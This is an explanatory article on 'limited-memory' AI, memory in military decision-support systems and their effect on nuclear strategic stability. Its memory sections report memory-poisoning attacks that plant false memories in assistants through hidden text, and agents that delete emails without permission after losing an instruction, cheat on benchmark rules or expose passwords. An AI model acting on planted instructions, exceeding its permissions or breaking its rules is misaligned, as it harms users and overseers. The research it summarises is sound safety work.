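# Limited-memory AI and autonomy in military decision support: what the category covers and why it matters for strategic stability

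## What limited-memory AI is, and the terms of the stability debate

Limited-memory AI is a popular name for AI systems that use recent observations to decide what to do but do not keep them as lasting experience. The usual example is a self-driving car, which tracks the vehicles around it while they are relevant but does not store those observations as driving experience. The name comes from a classification of AI into four types that Arend Hintze, then an assistant professor of integrative biology and computer science at Michigan State University, published in 2016.

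Armed forces use AI software to sort intelligence, compare courses of action and watch for attack, mostly with a person making the final decision. Whether this makes war between nuclear-armed states more or less likely is disputed. Part of the answer depends on what the software retains from one moment to the next. "Limited memory" is only a loose term for this, and specialists in military and nuclear affairs mostly don't use it.

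### Hintze's four types

*Understanding the four types of AI, from reactive robots to self-aware beings* (Robohub, 2016) reprints an essay by Hintze that first appeared on The Conversation, a site where academics write for the general public. Hintze was responding to a White House report on the future of AI, which he complained dealt almost entirely with machine learning and deep learning. He wanted to identify what such systems would still need before they resembled minds. His four types are stages on the way to a sentient machine. He did not intend them as an engineering classification, and some of the later problems with them come from people using them that way.

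A *reactive machine* responds only to the present. Hintze's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess grandmaster Garry Kasparov in the late 1990s. Deep Blue identified the pieces on the board, worked out which moves might come next and chose the best of them. It ignored earlier moves, except when applying a seldom-used rule about repeating a move three times. It looked many moves ahead, but this did not count as memory because each search started afresh from the current board. A reactive machine does the same thing whenever it faces the same situation, which Hintze thought was good for reliability but bad for real engagement with the world.

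A *limited-memory* machine also uses observations from the recent past. A self-driving car, for example, has to track the speed and direction of other cars, which takes more than one observation. If one camera frame puts a car 40 metres ahead and the next, a tenth of a second later, puts it 38 metres ahead, the gap is closing at 20 metres a second. The self-driving car adds such observations to a preprogrammed representation of the road, which includes lane markings, traffic lights and curves, and uses both to decide when to change lanes. But the observations are, in Hintze's words, "only transient", and the car does not store them in a library of experience like the one a human driver compiles over years.

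Hintze's other two types did not exist when he wrote. A machine with a *theory of mind* would represent the thoughts and feelings of other agents, as when a driver hears a horn and assumes that someone behind is impatient. A *self-aware* machine would also represent itself. Hintze illustrates this with the difference between wanting an item and knowing that one wants it.

### How the meaning shifted

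Later popular accounts kept Hintze's names but changed the boundary between reactive and limited-memory machines. IBM's *Understanding the different types of artificial intelligence* still describes limited memory as the use of past data for a limited time, without a long-term library. It adds that such systems can improve as they train on more data, and lists ChatGPT, Siri and Alexa as examples alongside self-driving cars. It classifies Netflix's recommendation engine as a reactive machine, although the engine uses a customer's viewing history.

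Coursera, the online-course company, credits Hintze in its guide to the four types of AI and writes that machine-learning models "tend to be reactive machines". It then describes limited-memory AI as the kind that gets smarter with more training data, which is true of machine learning in general, and lists self-driving cars under both types. Sandboxx, a military news site, defines a reactive machine as one that cannot learn, and so classes all of today's AI as limited-memory. The Netflix engine is therefore reactive for IBM and Coursera but limited-memory for Sandboxx, although they don't disagree about how it works.

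They disagree about which past information counts as memory. Developers train a model on old data before deployment. Once in use, the model receives new observations, which it may or may not retain. Hintze distinguished his first two types by how they handle these observations. Sandboxx distinguishes them by training, and IBM and Coursera rely partly on both.

### Reacting, remembering and learning

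Hintze gave no formulas, but three short ones make the difference exact. Write oₜ for what a system observes at moment t, aₜ for its output at that moment, and θ for its parameters, the numbers that training has set inside the model. A reactive system computes

aₜ = f(oₜ; θ).

Only the present observation goes in. A limited-memory system computes

aₜ = f(oₜ₋ₖ, …, oₜ; θ),

so that its output depends on the present observation and the k before it, while the parameters stay fixed. Anything older than that has no effect whatever. Two histories that differ only in what happened before the window opened lead to the same output (or, where the system adds a random element, to the same probabilities). A system that learns in use does something further. Its parameters change as it works:

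θₜ₊₁ = g(θₜ, oₜ, aₜ, rₜ),

where rₜ is whatever feedback arrives about how the last output turned out. An event can now leave a trace long after it has dropped out of the window, because it has altered the rule by which the system treats everything afterwards.

Training on past data sets the value of θ and does not appear in any of these lines as an observation. A neural network that labels one new satellite photograph at a time is reactive in Hintze's sense, even if developers trained it on a million earlier ones. So Coursera is right about many machine-learning models. IBM is also right about ChatGPT, because of what a chatbot takes as input rather than how much data it was trained on. The input includes the earlier part of the conversation, up to the limit of the context window, which is the amount of text the chatbot can take into account at one time.

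The formulas leave some ambiguity. Netflix's engine is reactive if it receives a customer's whole viewing history as one file, because that file is the present observation, but it has a memory if each film counts as a separate observation. Even Deep Blue needed some game history to apply the repetition rule. Classifying systems by memory therefore requires a definition of a single observation, which writers who use the label seldom give. Software agents that write notes to an outside file and read them back weeks later are hard to classify for another reason, since their parameters stay fixed yet they may lose little information.

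Learning in use is also easy to confuse with retraining. A manufacturer can collect recordings from its cars, train a new model on them and install it the following month. The company then keeps observations that the car itself held only briefly. Military software can be retrained in the same way, and Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, mention retraining in changing conditions among the attractions of AI for armed forces. A system that learns in use instead changes its own parameters in the field. Shanahan wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (September 2025) that there was no evidence that anyone had fielded a true self-learning system, and that large language models, despite some appearances, do not learn continuously in use. The difference matters for certification because a system with fixed parameters goes into service as tested,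 while one that goes on learning will have changed since its test.

### The label in military writing

Hintze's scheme has some military users besides Sandboxx. In *Separating Buzz from Method*, Tuck (2024), a director at Bohemia Interactive Simulations, explains the four types to people who buy and build military training systems. Her example of a reactive machine is an automated turret that fires as soon as its sensors detect an enemy vehicle. Her example of a limited-memory machine is a surveillance drone that keeps the last few minutes of flight data to steer round obstacles and carries nothing over to its next mission. Her worked examples, such as a marksmanship trainer for a new private, refer to neural networks, deep learning, expert models and genetic algorithms and do not use the four types.

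Reference works for officers and diplomats sort AI by properties other than memory. Brookings (2024) publishes a glossary that American experts compiled for an unofficial dialogue with Chinese counterparts on AI and national security, drawing on government publications where they could. Its entries include machine learning, deep learning, neural networks, autonomy and automation, but not limited memory, even after additions in 2025 and January 2026. The glossary is unofficial, but it is a fair guide to the vocabulary American officials use.

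*The JAPCC AI Handbook* (Chochtoulas, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026) was written for NATO commanders by staff of the Joint Air Power Competence Centre in Germany, and likewise does not represent NATO's views. It divides AI into narrow, general and superintelligent, and places almost all current military systems in the narrow class, which perform a specific task such as recognising images or translating. It comes closest to the formal distinction above in a section on "frozen" and "adaptive" AI, and in a warning that adaptive systems are especially hard to test and certify.

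Nuclear specialists use much the same terms. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, refers to narrow AI, machine learning and expert systems, which apply rules taken from human experts. Its glossary explains two concepts related to memory, context windows and the retrieval of outside documents. It has no entry for limited-memory AI, even though the primer cites IBM's page on the types of AI as its source on expert systems. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) contrasts machine learning with older rule-based programs and then bases its argument on particular uses of AI.

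These writers probably don't lose much. Wood and colleagues argue that even "AI" is too broad a word for useful debate, because a criticism that holds for one kind of military system often fails for another. They would prefer people to name the system and its task. "Limited memory" in IBM's sense is also too broad, though less so. It puts Tuck's drone in the same class as ChatGPT, yet few criticisms of the drone's obstacle avoidance would also be reasons to distrust a chatbot's summary of an intelligence report.

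### Decision support and nuclear command

The category most of this literature uses is the *decision-support system*, software that gives people information, assessments or recommendations and leaves the formal decision to them. Wood and colleagues date these systems to the 1970s, when they ran on elaborate decision trees that specialists wrote by hand. To explain where the software fits, they use Colonel John Boyd's account of decision-making as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In the observing and orienting stages, the software sifts raw intelligence and assembles a picture of the situation. In the deciding stage, it can generate, evaluate and rank possible courses of action.

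One of their examples, MetaConstellation from the American company Palantir, shows how badly a memory label fits a whole product. It combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship transponders and social media. According to Palantir, it alerts users when conditions they set in advance are met, and lets them ask questions in plain English. Its vision models also follow objects over time. Within this one interface, an alert on a single reading can be purely reactive, following a vehicle requires a short memory, and a dialogue in English may require a longer one.

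The word "formal" matters in the definition because a human may have authority over a decision but little influence on it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks options for a commander. They think this neglect rests on a mistaken presumption that a final human decision is a sufficient safeguard. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini also accept that these systems "formally preserve human authority over the use of force", but argue that lack of time and the opacity of the software can marginalise the human.

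*NC3* (nuclear command, control and communications) consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which a state warns, directs and restrains its nuclear forces. Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, distinguishes it from NC2, nuclear command and control, as American doctrine does. NC2 is the authority that the president exercises over nuclear operations. Its functions are managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces to carry out the decision. NC3 is the means of performing these functions. The boundary is less clear in practice than on paper. Shanahan writes that the US Air Force alone owns over 100 separate NC3 systems, and that a very large number of conventional sensors and networks feed into the nuclear enterprise or could do so.

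Much of the current debate concerns these nuclear-adjacent systems. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) observes that military AI without any nuclear role may still change the conditions in which leaders make nuclear decisions, for example by speeding up threat detection and response.

### Crisis stability and strategic stability

*Second-strike capability* is the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Its most survivable elements are mobile missile launchers and submerged submarines, because an attacker cannot reliably destroy forces it cannot find. *Crisis stability* means that neither side in a crisis gains by striking first, and it depends heavily on both sides having second-strike capability.

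A small calculation shows the connection. Let P be the value that a side puts on the crisis ending without war, F the value of striking first, and S the value of suffering the other side's first strike, where P is better than F and F is better than S. If q is the side's estimate of the chance that the other will attack, then waiting is worth (1 − q)P + qS, and striking first looks better as soon as

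q > (P − F) / (P − S).

For example, P could be 0 and S −100. If the rival's forces would survive an attack and retaliate, striking first is nearly as bad as being the victim, so F might be −90, and a leader would have to be more than 90 per cent sure of an attack for striking first to make sense. If a first strike could destroy most of the rival's forces, F might be −20, and the leader would only have to be more than 20 per cent sure. These figures are invented, and real leaders do not calculate like this, but the model shows two different ways software could do harm. It could raise q by giving a false alarm, or raise F by making submarines easier to track.

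Authors disagree on the definition of *strategic stability*, the wider term. Shanahan adopts the nuclear scholar James Acton's definition, under which a deterrence relationship is stable if neither party has, or thinks it has, a reason to change its force posture for fear that the other might use nuclear weapons in a crisis. Horowitz emphasizes the absence of pressure to strike first. He considers a relationship stable when the countries in it perceive a stable balance of power and so have no need to start or escalate a war, except by deliberate choice. The Brookings glossary defines strategic stability as an impermanent condition in which neither side has a rational incentive to begin using military force of any kind. Shanahan also notes, following Acton, that some authors use the term to mean the absence of armed conflict between nuclear powers, or even peaceful and harmonious relations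 in general.

Whether a technology counts as destabilizing can depend on the definition of stability. Suppose a state acquires software that finds mobile launchers, and its rival responds by building more launchers, though neither is tempted to attack. Acton would call the relationship unstable, but it is still stable by the glossary's definition. If fast targeting software makes a limited conventional attack worthwhile, the relationship is unstable by the glossary's definition but may still be stable by Acton's. Horowitz would count a war that starts from a faulty warning as a failure of stability, because his definition allows only deliberate war in a stable relationship. His definition is the closest to what worries most people in the AI debate, which is that rivals will come to see a need to start or escalate a war out of fear of each other's forces.

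Hintze's label does little to address that fear because it describes how a machine uses information about the past, not what the machine has authority to do. In Tuck's own examples, the turret stores no data but opens fire by itself, while the drone keeps several minutes of data and uses it only to avoid obstacles, though it is the more advanced machine by the measure of memory. Anyone assessing a system that advises commanders or warns of attack therefore has to ask separately what it retains, for how long and in what form, and what it may do before a person has approved.

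## What a military AI system remembers and what it loses

A military AI system can hold information about the past in four places: its parameters, a running estimate of the present situation, its context window, and an external store that it can search or write to. The transient observations in Hintze's Robohub essay correspond to the running estimate and the context window.

| Kind of memory | What enters | How long it stays | Who can inspect or delete it |
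|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Patterns from the training data | Until the developer retrains or replaces the model | The developer can replace the whole model, but nobody can reliably find and remove a single item |
| Running estimate | Each new sensor reading, blended into a few numbers | Each reading fades over seconds or minutes | An operator can see or reset the estimate, but cannot recover the readings behind it unless another system logged them |
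| Context window | Instructions, messages, documents and search results from the current session | Until the session ends or the software shortens it | Whoever runs the software can read and edit the text |
| Outside store | Documents, database records, and notes that the system writes for itself | Until someone deletes it | Anyone with access can search it and usually delete single records |

Where a system holds information matters when that information turns out to be wrong. Suppose an assistant for air-defence officers receives a report that a rival has moved bombers to a forward base, and the source then withdraws the report. An officer can delete it from the archive in seconds. But the text may also be in an open session, or in a summary of that session that no longer names the source. If the developer has meanwhile trained a new model on the archive, nobody can identify the parameters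 that hold the report, and the only sure remedy is to retrain without it.

### The running estimate

Radar readings are noisy, so a tracker that plotted each one as it came would show aircraft jumping about the screen. The simplest cure is exponential smoothing:

new estimate = α × observation + (1 − α) × old estimate,

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer chooses. The old estimate was itself a blend of an observation and a still older estimate. Writing this out step by step shows that a reading from k steps back has the weight α(1 − α)^k. With α = 0.3, the latest reading counts for 30 per cent of the estimate, the one before it for 21 per cent, and a reading ten steps back for about 0.8 per cent. All the readings older than that add up to about 2 per cent. The system only has to store one number. Strictly speaking no reading ever loses all its influence, but in practice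 this tracker's memory is about a dozen readings long.

A smaller α gives a steadier estimate that responds more slowly when the target turns. If the errors in successive readings are independent, an α of 0.3 makes the estimate's typical error less than half that of a single reading.

Suppose radar places an aircraft 300, 285 and then 270 km from a base at one-minute intervals. A reactive system uses only the last reading, which doesn't show whether the aircraft is approaching, leaving or circling. A system with a short memory can compare the readings and calculate that the aircraft is closing at 15 km a minute and will arrive in 18 minutes if it continues at that rate.

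Smoothing only the distance would work badly here. With α = 0.3 and a starting estimate of 300 km, the estimate after the third reading is 288 km, and the error would grow to 35 km if the aircraft kept coming. Practical tracking filters therefore estimate speed as well as distance. They predict the target's next position, compare it with the new reading, and move the estimate part of the way towards the reading. Here the filter would predict 255 km. If the radar then gave 258 km and the filter moved 30 per cent of the way, the new estimate would be 255.9 km. The Kalman filter, the standard tool for this work, also recalculates that percentage at every step, based on how uncertain the prediction and the reading are.

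Missile warning needs the same kind of memory, because it takes several readings to establish a trajectory. Mishra and Reiner describe early-warning systems in which rule-based AI identifies a launch and its trajectory from sensor data and passes the result to human operators for validation. They also describe Pathfinder, which the North American Aerospace Defense Command uses to combine data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors that previously fed separate systems. Combining sensors gives a fuller view of the current situation without requiring the system to keep past readings for longer.

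Flight logs from earlier weeks could change the assessment of the aircraft. They might show that it flies this route every day and turns back well short of the base, in which case the 18-minute warning is probably a false alarm. No tracking filter holds that information, because the previous day's readings no longer affect its estimate. But the logs could also mislead. A rival planning an attack could fly the same route for a month beforehand, until nobody worried about it. If people or software assume that a routine flight will stay routine, longer memory makes a false alarm less likely but a missed attack more likely.

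### What language models do with long inputs

Most language models keep the text itself instead of reducing it to a few numbers, up to a limit called the context window. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) lists context windows of a million tokens for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and 256,000 for the open-weight Kimi K2.6. A token is a word or part of a word, so a million-token window would hold several thousand pages of reports.

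A model can have a fact in its window and still fail to use it. At each step, the model gives every earlier token a score and converts the scores into shares of its attention. If s* is the score of the evidence it needs and sⱼ are the scores of everything else, the evidence gets the share

e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(sⱼ)).

In an invented example where the evidence scores 10 and a thousand irrelevant tokens each score 0, the evidence gets about 96 per cent of the attention. Adding one rival token that also scores 10 cuts its share to 49 per cent. This shows why the kind of text in the window could matter more than the amount.

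Researchers disagree about whether input length alone harms a model's performance. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted irrelevant text between the facts of a problem and the question about it, and checked separately whether the model could still recite the problem word for word. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could recite 970 of 1,000 exam problems, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2 per cent. Performance also fell when they used blank spaces as filler, and even when they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. The effect varied greatly between the models tested, all of which are now old. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost only one percentage point on the exam questions, while Claude 3.5 lost almost 68.

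Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes the explanation, at least for looking things up. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text and asked for the code. When the rest of the text was neutral, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly at least 96 per cent of the time, even at 32,000 tokens. When the rest consisted of similar sentences, some of which gave the river a different code, accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 per cent. Similar sentences about other things lowered accuracy only slightly. Masking the neutral text lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points, while leaving it visible had no effect, so Liu argues that masking itself lowers accuracy and so cannot show the effect of length.

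Liu used one artificial task to test models far smaller than those an armed force would probably use for analysis. The text did not indicate which code was correct, so a human reader would also have had to guess. Still, intelligence files contain this kind of conflict. A missile launcher may be at one site on Monday and another on Thursday, and two sources may disagree about both. Dates and sources on every report would give a model a basis for choosing, which Liu's sentences lacked. Liu also concedes that length may harm reasoning more than retrieval, because blank padding lowered the same small model's exam score from 59.1 to 36 per cent.

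*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on inputs of up to 512,000 tokens. The leading commercial models scored close to the maximum at recalling facts but did much worse at *state tracking*, which means working out the current situation from a long series of changes, such as which cup hides a ball after many swaps. On tasks involving cups, piles of coins and stock market orders, they often did no better than simple strategies such as guessing. As inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, some models lost as much as 80 per cent of their score on the new tasks.

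Yen and colleagues point out that state tracking requires only a fixed amount of memory, however long the input. The tracking filter for the aircraft needed only two numbers, and an ordinary program can solve the cup game in a few lines. The researchers told the models not to rely on code, so a deployed system could do better by using such a program to track state. That is a good reason not to ask a language model to keep a running count of a rival's forces by reading every report.

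Interpreting the weeks of flight logs requires another ability, *pattern learning*, which LEAPS tests with tasks such as predicting a chess player's next move from a long record of games. Some models improved at moderate lengths, but performance then declined as the record grew, even though more examples should make the task easier. Putting a month of logs in the context window therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will detect the pattern in the aircraft's flights.

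### What a summary leaves out

When a session outgrows the context window, the software has to shorten it, usually by having the model write a summary that replaces the conversation so far. Engineers call this *context compaction*. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that whatever the summary omits is unavailable to the model for the rest of the session. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), specific numbers, exceptions to general rules and fine distinctions are lost first.

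Instructions can be lost too. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent built on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to go through an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction, when the user only prompted it to continue, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had omitted the instruction to wait. In a larger set of tests, with several models and summarising methods, summaries kept only 17 per cent of such side constraints on average.

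Stronger models do better but have the same weakness. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave frontier agents programming tasks with three rules against cheating, including one to stay off the internet. The first summary dropped about one rule on average, and the tenth lacked about two. Each summary starts from the previous one, so a lost rule does not come back. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted about half a rule per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7 of the three, although the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints. The agents that cheated had started cheating before the first summary, so the experiment doesn't show that losing a rule leads to breaking it. Wang and colleagues' inbox case is better evidence for that.

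In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries kept 81 per cent of what users had asked for, compared with 17 per cent in Wang and colleagues' tests. Wang's tests mostly used weaker models and typically placed one instruction at the start of a long, unrelated history. In the real sessions, summaries lost only 6 per cent of the requirements about what to build, but 37 per cent of the instructions about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, which doesn't include prohibitions.

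None of these experiments used diplomatic messages, but the same thing could happen to a conciliatory signal. Over three days of a crisis, a model might log 400 reports of a rival's troop movements and one message, sent through a third country, saying that the rival will keep its bombers grounded while talks continue. A summary might record only that the rival is still mobilising, which would be accurate but would omit the best reason to wait. The message is an exception to the trend, and it is irrelevant if the model's task is to list signs of attack.

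Repetition would help, since Wang and colleagues found that a constraint survives more often if the user restates it. They also preserved over 90 per cent of constraints by copying them to a separate list and attaching it to every summary. A similar list could hold a rival's offers and assurances, but software would first have to recognise them, and a diplomatic hint is probably harder to spot than an instruction such as "do not delete any emails".

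### Agents that keep notes

The agents in Salle and colleagues' study worked for hours and processed more text than many context windows hold. They could do this because their progress was stored in files, which they reread after each summary. Other agents carry memory from one session to the next. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's computer and keeps its memory as plain text files.

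Mishra and Reiner expect military AI agents to have memory systems that give them a lasting understanding of an extended operation, possibly within four or five years. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, discuss commercial databases that combine current status with historical patterns and reason about both. They consider this useful for situational awareness but object to letting such agents drive command decisions. They argue that a record of which data led to a recommendation is necessary for accountability but does not morally justify acting on that recommendation.

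An outside store would give an assistant continuity, letting it compare today's aircraft with last month's or find the exact wording of an assurance that its summary had left out. Direct evidence of these gains is harder to find. In Salle and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 did no worse after 16 or more compactions, which fits their view that an agent can recover most of what it needs from its files. But giving agents a full copy of the earlier conversation didn't improve results, and on one set of tasks GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with it. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports a small test in which an agent acted on the correct, latest value in only 30 of the 55 cases where the memory system supplied it.

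A memory store built up over weeks will hold several versions of the same fact, and a search can return an outdated one. Software usually searches by similarity to the question, and "the brigade is at the border" and "the brigade has left the border" are both very similar to a question about where the brigade is. In *StaleBench* (2026), which used real facts that had changed over time, similarity search returned the outdated version 53 per cent of the time. Sorting by date would fix some of this, but not the problem that *PACMI* (2026) raises, where new evidence overturns one record and also the later conclusions that rest on it. If an agent noted that a brigade was at the border, then that an attack was likely, and then that a nearby base should be on alert, correcting the first note leaves the other two in place.

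An adversary can also plant records. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid text in documents and web pages to make assistants store false memories about their users. GPT-5.5 stored them in up to 99.8 per cent of cases. A false memory could lie dormant over several conversations, and once an assistant retrieved it, it led to the action the attacker wanted in 60 to 89 per cent of evaluations. Attacks in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) succeeded about half the time on average. According to that paper, the underlying weakness is that agents retrieve stored entries without checking where they came from. Intelligence systems are exposed to such attacks because much of what they read comes from the adversary.

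An agent's behaviour can move away from what its testers saw even without an attacker. Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave an agent the same requests as routine history built up in its memory, and compared each answer with the same model's answer without memory. In simulated office work, memory caused agents that searched their whole history broadly to give unsafe answers to as many as 30 to 50 per cent of the requests. In one case, an agent used an outdated address despite a correction in the current thread. Agents that ran on the user's computer exposed more passwords as harmless notes accumulated, in all seven combinations of model and platform, and none flagged the problem. The office requests had already caused trouble in a pilot, so the rates are a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use. A more basic random sample showed lower rates but the same upward trend.

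The change can be sudden. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes an agent whose safety was stable until it collapsed in the 60th round. A model with fixed parameters can behave differently in its sixth month of service because of what its store contains, so Shanahan's point that nobody appears to have fielded a true self-learning system is less reassuring than it sounds. A test with an empty store would not reveal the change. Testers would have to repeat the test as the store grows, or limit what the system may write there.

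### Whether the category is still useful

"Limited memory" is arguably worth keeping as a category because it identifies a property that matters for safety. If a system's output depends only on the last ten minutes of readings, testers know that nothing older can affect it, and an operator can reset it to the state that was tested. A false report is lost when the session ends. In Al-Tawaha and colleagues' office tests, the agent that kept only recent exchanges had a low and roughly constant rate of unsafe answers, while the rates for most of the other agents rose. Many military components, such as radar trackers and obstacle avoidance, also fit the definition well.

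Whether a system has limited memory depends on how it is configured. A language model connected to a folder of notes no longer has limited memory in any useful sense, because the resulting agent may act on a note it wrote six weeks earlier.

Hintze's scheme has no place for such an agent. He treated machines that remember their experiences as an unsolved problem, and his next type is a machine that understands other minds, which a folder of notes does not provide. The agent's notes may not count as experience in his sense, but that is no reason to call its memory limited. A driver's experience changes how he drives without his having to look anything up, while an agent has to find the right note and then act on it, and agents often fail at one or the other. Even so, a note planted last month is as dangerous to an officer relying on the agent as a bad habit would be.

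The label "limited-memory" is still useful for a single component if someone states the limit, as in "a tracker that keeps ten minutes of radar data." The phrase "a limited-memory command assistant" is too vague to be a useful specification, because the assistant could start each session with nothing or with a year of its own notes.

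## How much a decision-support system may do on its own

An engineer can set how much a system remembers independently of how much it may do without approval, as the turret and the drone in Tuck's examples showed.

In the notation used earlier, autonomy concerns what happens to the output aₜ, regardless of how much memory goes into the function f. Let D be the set of outputs that a system may carry out without a person's approval. The system acts if aₜ is in D and otherwise waits for approval. Harpy, an Israeli munition that Wood and colleagues list among the older autonomous weapons, circles until it picks up a radar signal and then dives at the source. It needs very little memory, but its D includes an attack. An analyst's assistant could search ten years of intelligence reports and still have a D that contains only "display this text". Someone could later add "send these coordinates to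 the missile battery" by changing a permission, without changing the model or its notes.

Memory affects how risky it is to enlarge D. An agent's behaviour can change as its notes accumulate, so a permission that was reasonable in the first month may not be in the sixth.

### Grading each function separately

In 2000 the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. They divided the work a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can be anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic, and a single system can automate each to a different degree.

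A ten-level scale that Sheridan worked on in the 1970s describes how much of the choice of action is left to the computer. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a complete set of alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 to level 9 it acts first and tells the person less and less about it. At level 10 it acts without any human involvement.

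Military writers more often describe human control by its place in a loop. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) defines three such places. A person in the loop has to authorise the use of force, a person on the loop can veto it but may have only a short time to do so, and a system with people off the loop finds and attacks targets without them. On the ten-level scale, in the loop covers levels 2 to 5, on the loop corresponds to level 6, and off the loop starts at level 7. A commander who compares a dozen options and one who approves the only option on the screen are both in the loop, although the first does much more of the deciding.

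The loop terms also leave out the first two functions, which are the ones a decision-support system mainly performs. The table compares Harpy with Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting software.

| Function | Harpy | Maven, as officials and its maker describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Listens for radar signals by itself | Collects data from more than 150 sources by itself |
| Analysing it | Makes a simple check of the signal | Detects and classifies objects |
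| Choosing an action | Picks the radar to attack | Proposes targets and weapons, and a person chooses |
| Carrying it out | Dives at the radar | A person orders the strike |

Harpy has more autonomy than Maven in choosing and acting, but Maven automates far more analysis. A single scale cannot show both differences. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes a scale with five levels, from assistive AI to highly autonomous systems, and lists the human role and main risk at each. Harpy would probably be at level 4, which covers systems that select and act within a defined mission, and Maven between levels 1 and 2. The scale is useful for showing how responsibility moves from the commander to the designers as autonomy increases, but Maven's low rating might lead a buyer to think that it decides very little.

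Bode objects to dividing tasks according to what people and machines each do best, which she says Parasuraman and his colleagues do. She argues that handing a task to a machine creates new weaknesses as well as removing human ones. For example, people are bad at staying alert while they watch a machine work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had already warned that automation changes what people do, so her objection applies mainly to crude uses of their model. A more serious problem is that the four functions depend on each other, so nobody can choose an option that the software discarded during analysis.

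### From sensor to order

Suppose, using invented figures, that an armed force is looking for 100 mobile missile launchers among 10,000 vehicles in a day's satellite images. The detection software flags 90 per cent of the launchers and 2 per cent of the other vehicles. That makes 90 launchers and 198 other vehicles, so fewer than one flag in three is correct. The software also drops the other ten launchers before an analyst looks at anything, and the analyst has no particular reason to search for them. A more sensitive setting would recover some of the ten but produce more false flags.

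The next step is fusion, in which software combines the flags with other evidence. The odds that a flagged vehicle is a launcher are 90 to 198. Suppose there is also an intercepted telephone call that would be ten times as likely if a launcher were there than if not. The call multiplies the odds by ten, which raises the probability from 31 to 82 per cent. A social-media post that is five times as likely if a launcher is there raises it again, to 96 per cent. But if the person who wrote the post had heard about the launcher from someone on the call, the post adds no new evidence and the probability should stay at 82 per cent. By the time an analyst sees a number, the software has already decided which records refer to the same vehicle and which sources count as independent.

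Target nomination turns these probabilities into a ranked list. One simple method is to multiply the military value of each target by the probability that the identification is correct. A launcher worth 10 points with a probability of 50 per cent scores 5, while a supply depot worth 6 points with a probability of 90 per cent scores 5.4 and ranks higher. A commander who valued the launcher at 12 points would have ranked it first. Somebody chose the values earlier, perhaps for another operation. If the screen shows only the top twenty targets, those values also affect which targets the commander never sees. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that training can distort the ranking, for example by rewarding a system for nominating unimportant targets that are easy to confirm.

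They also describe what might happen next. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it, and the system pairs aircraft with munitions to limit the risk to civilians and friendly forces. When new intelligence shows that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only forces already in the area. The system suggests a weapon with a larger blast radius and gives a new estimate of civilian harm. The analyst, the commander and a military lawyer can then weigh the extra harm against the chance that the target will escape.

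This is decision support working well, because the people involved know what they are trading off. Still, the software has determined which courses of action they compare, and all of them are strikes. A commander doesn't need software to think of waiting another day, but it won't show the advantages of waiting beside those of the strikes unless someone has made waiting an option.

At the approval stage, the software orders the options, chooses which to recommend and determines how much of the evidence appears on the first screen. Automation bias may then lead people to accept the recommendation without much checking.

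A weapon may still make some targeting choices after a commander approves its use. Wood and colleagues describe missiles that select a particular ship or vehicle from a group, within limits people set before launch, and drones that can finish an attack on their own if jamming cuts the link to the operator. In such cases the commander has approved a kind of target in a certain area, and the weapon selects the specific one.

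The results of a strike then go back into the system. Annett and Giordano warn that commanders may judge the strike through the same data systems that led to it. If the detection software mistook a lorry for a launcher, it may well report the burnt-out lorry as a destroyed launcher.

### Project Maven

Maven is the best-documented system that covers most of this sequence. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, it began in April 2017 under Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, to apply machine learning to drone footage. Google was the first technology partner but left in 2018 after employees protested. Palantir took over and built what is now the Maven Smart System.

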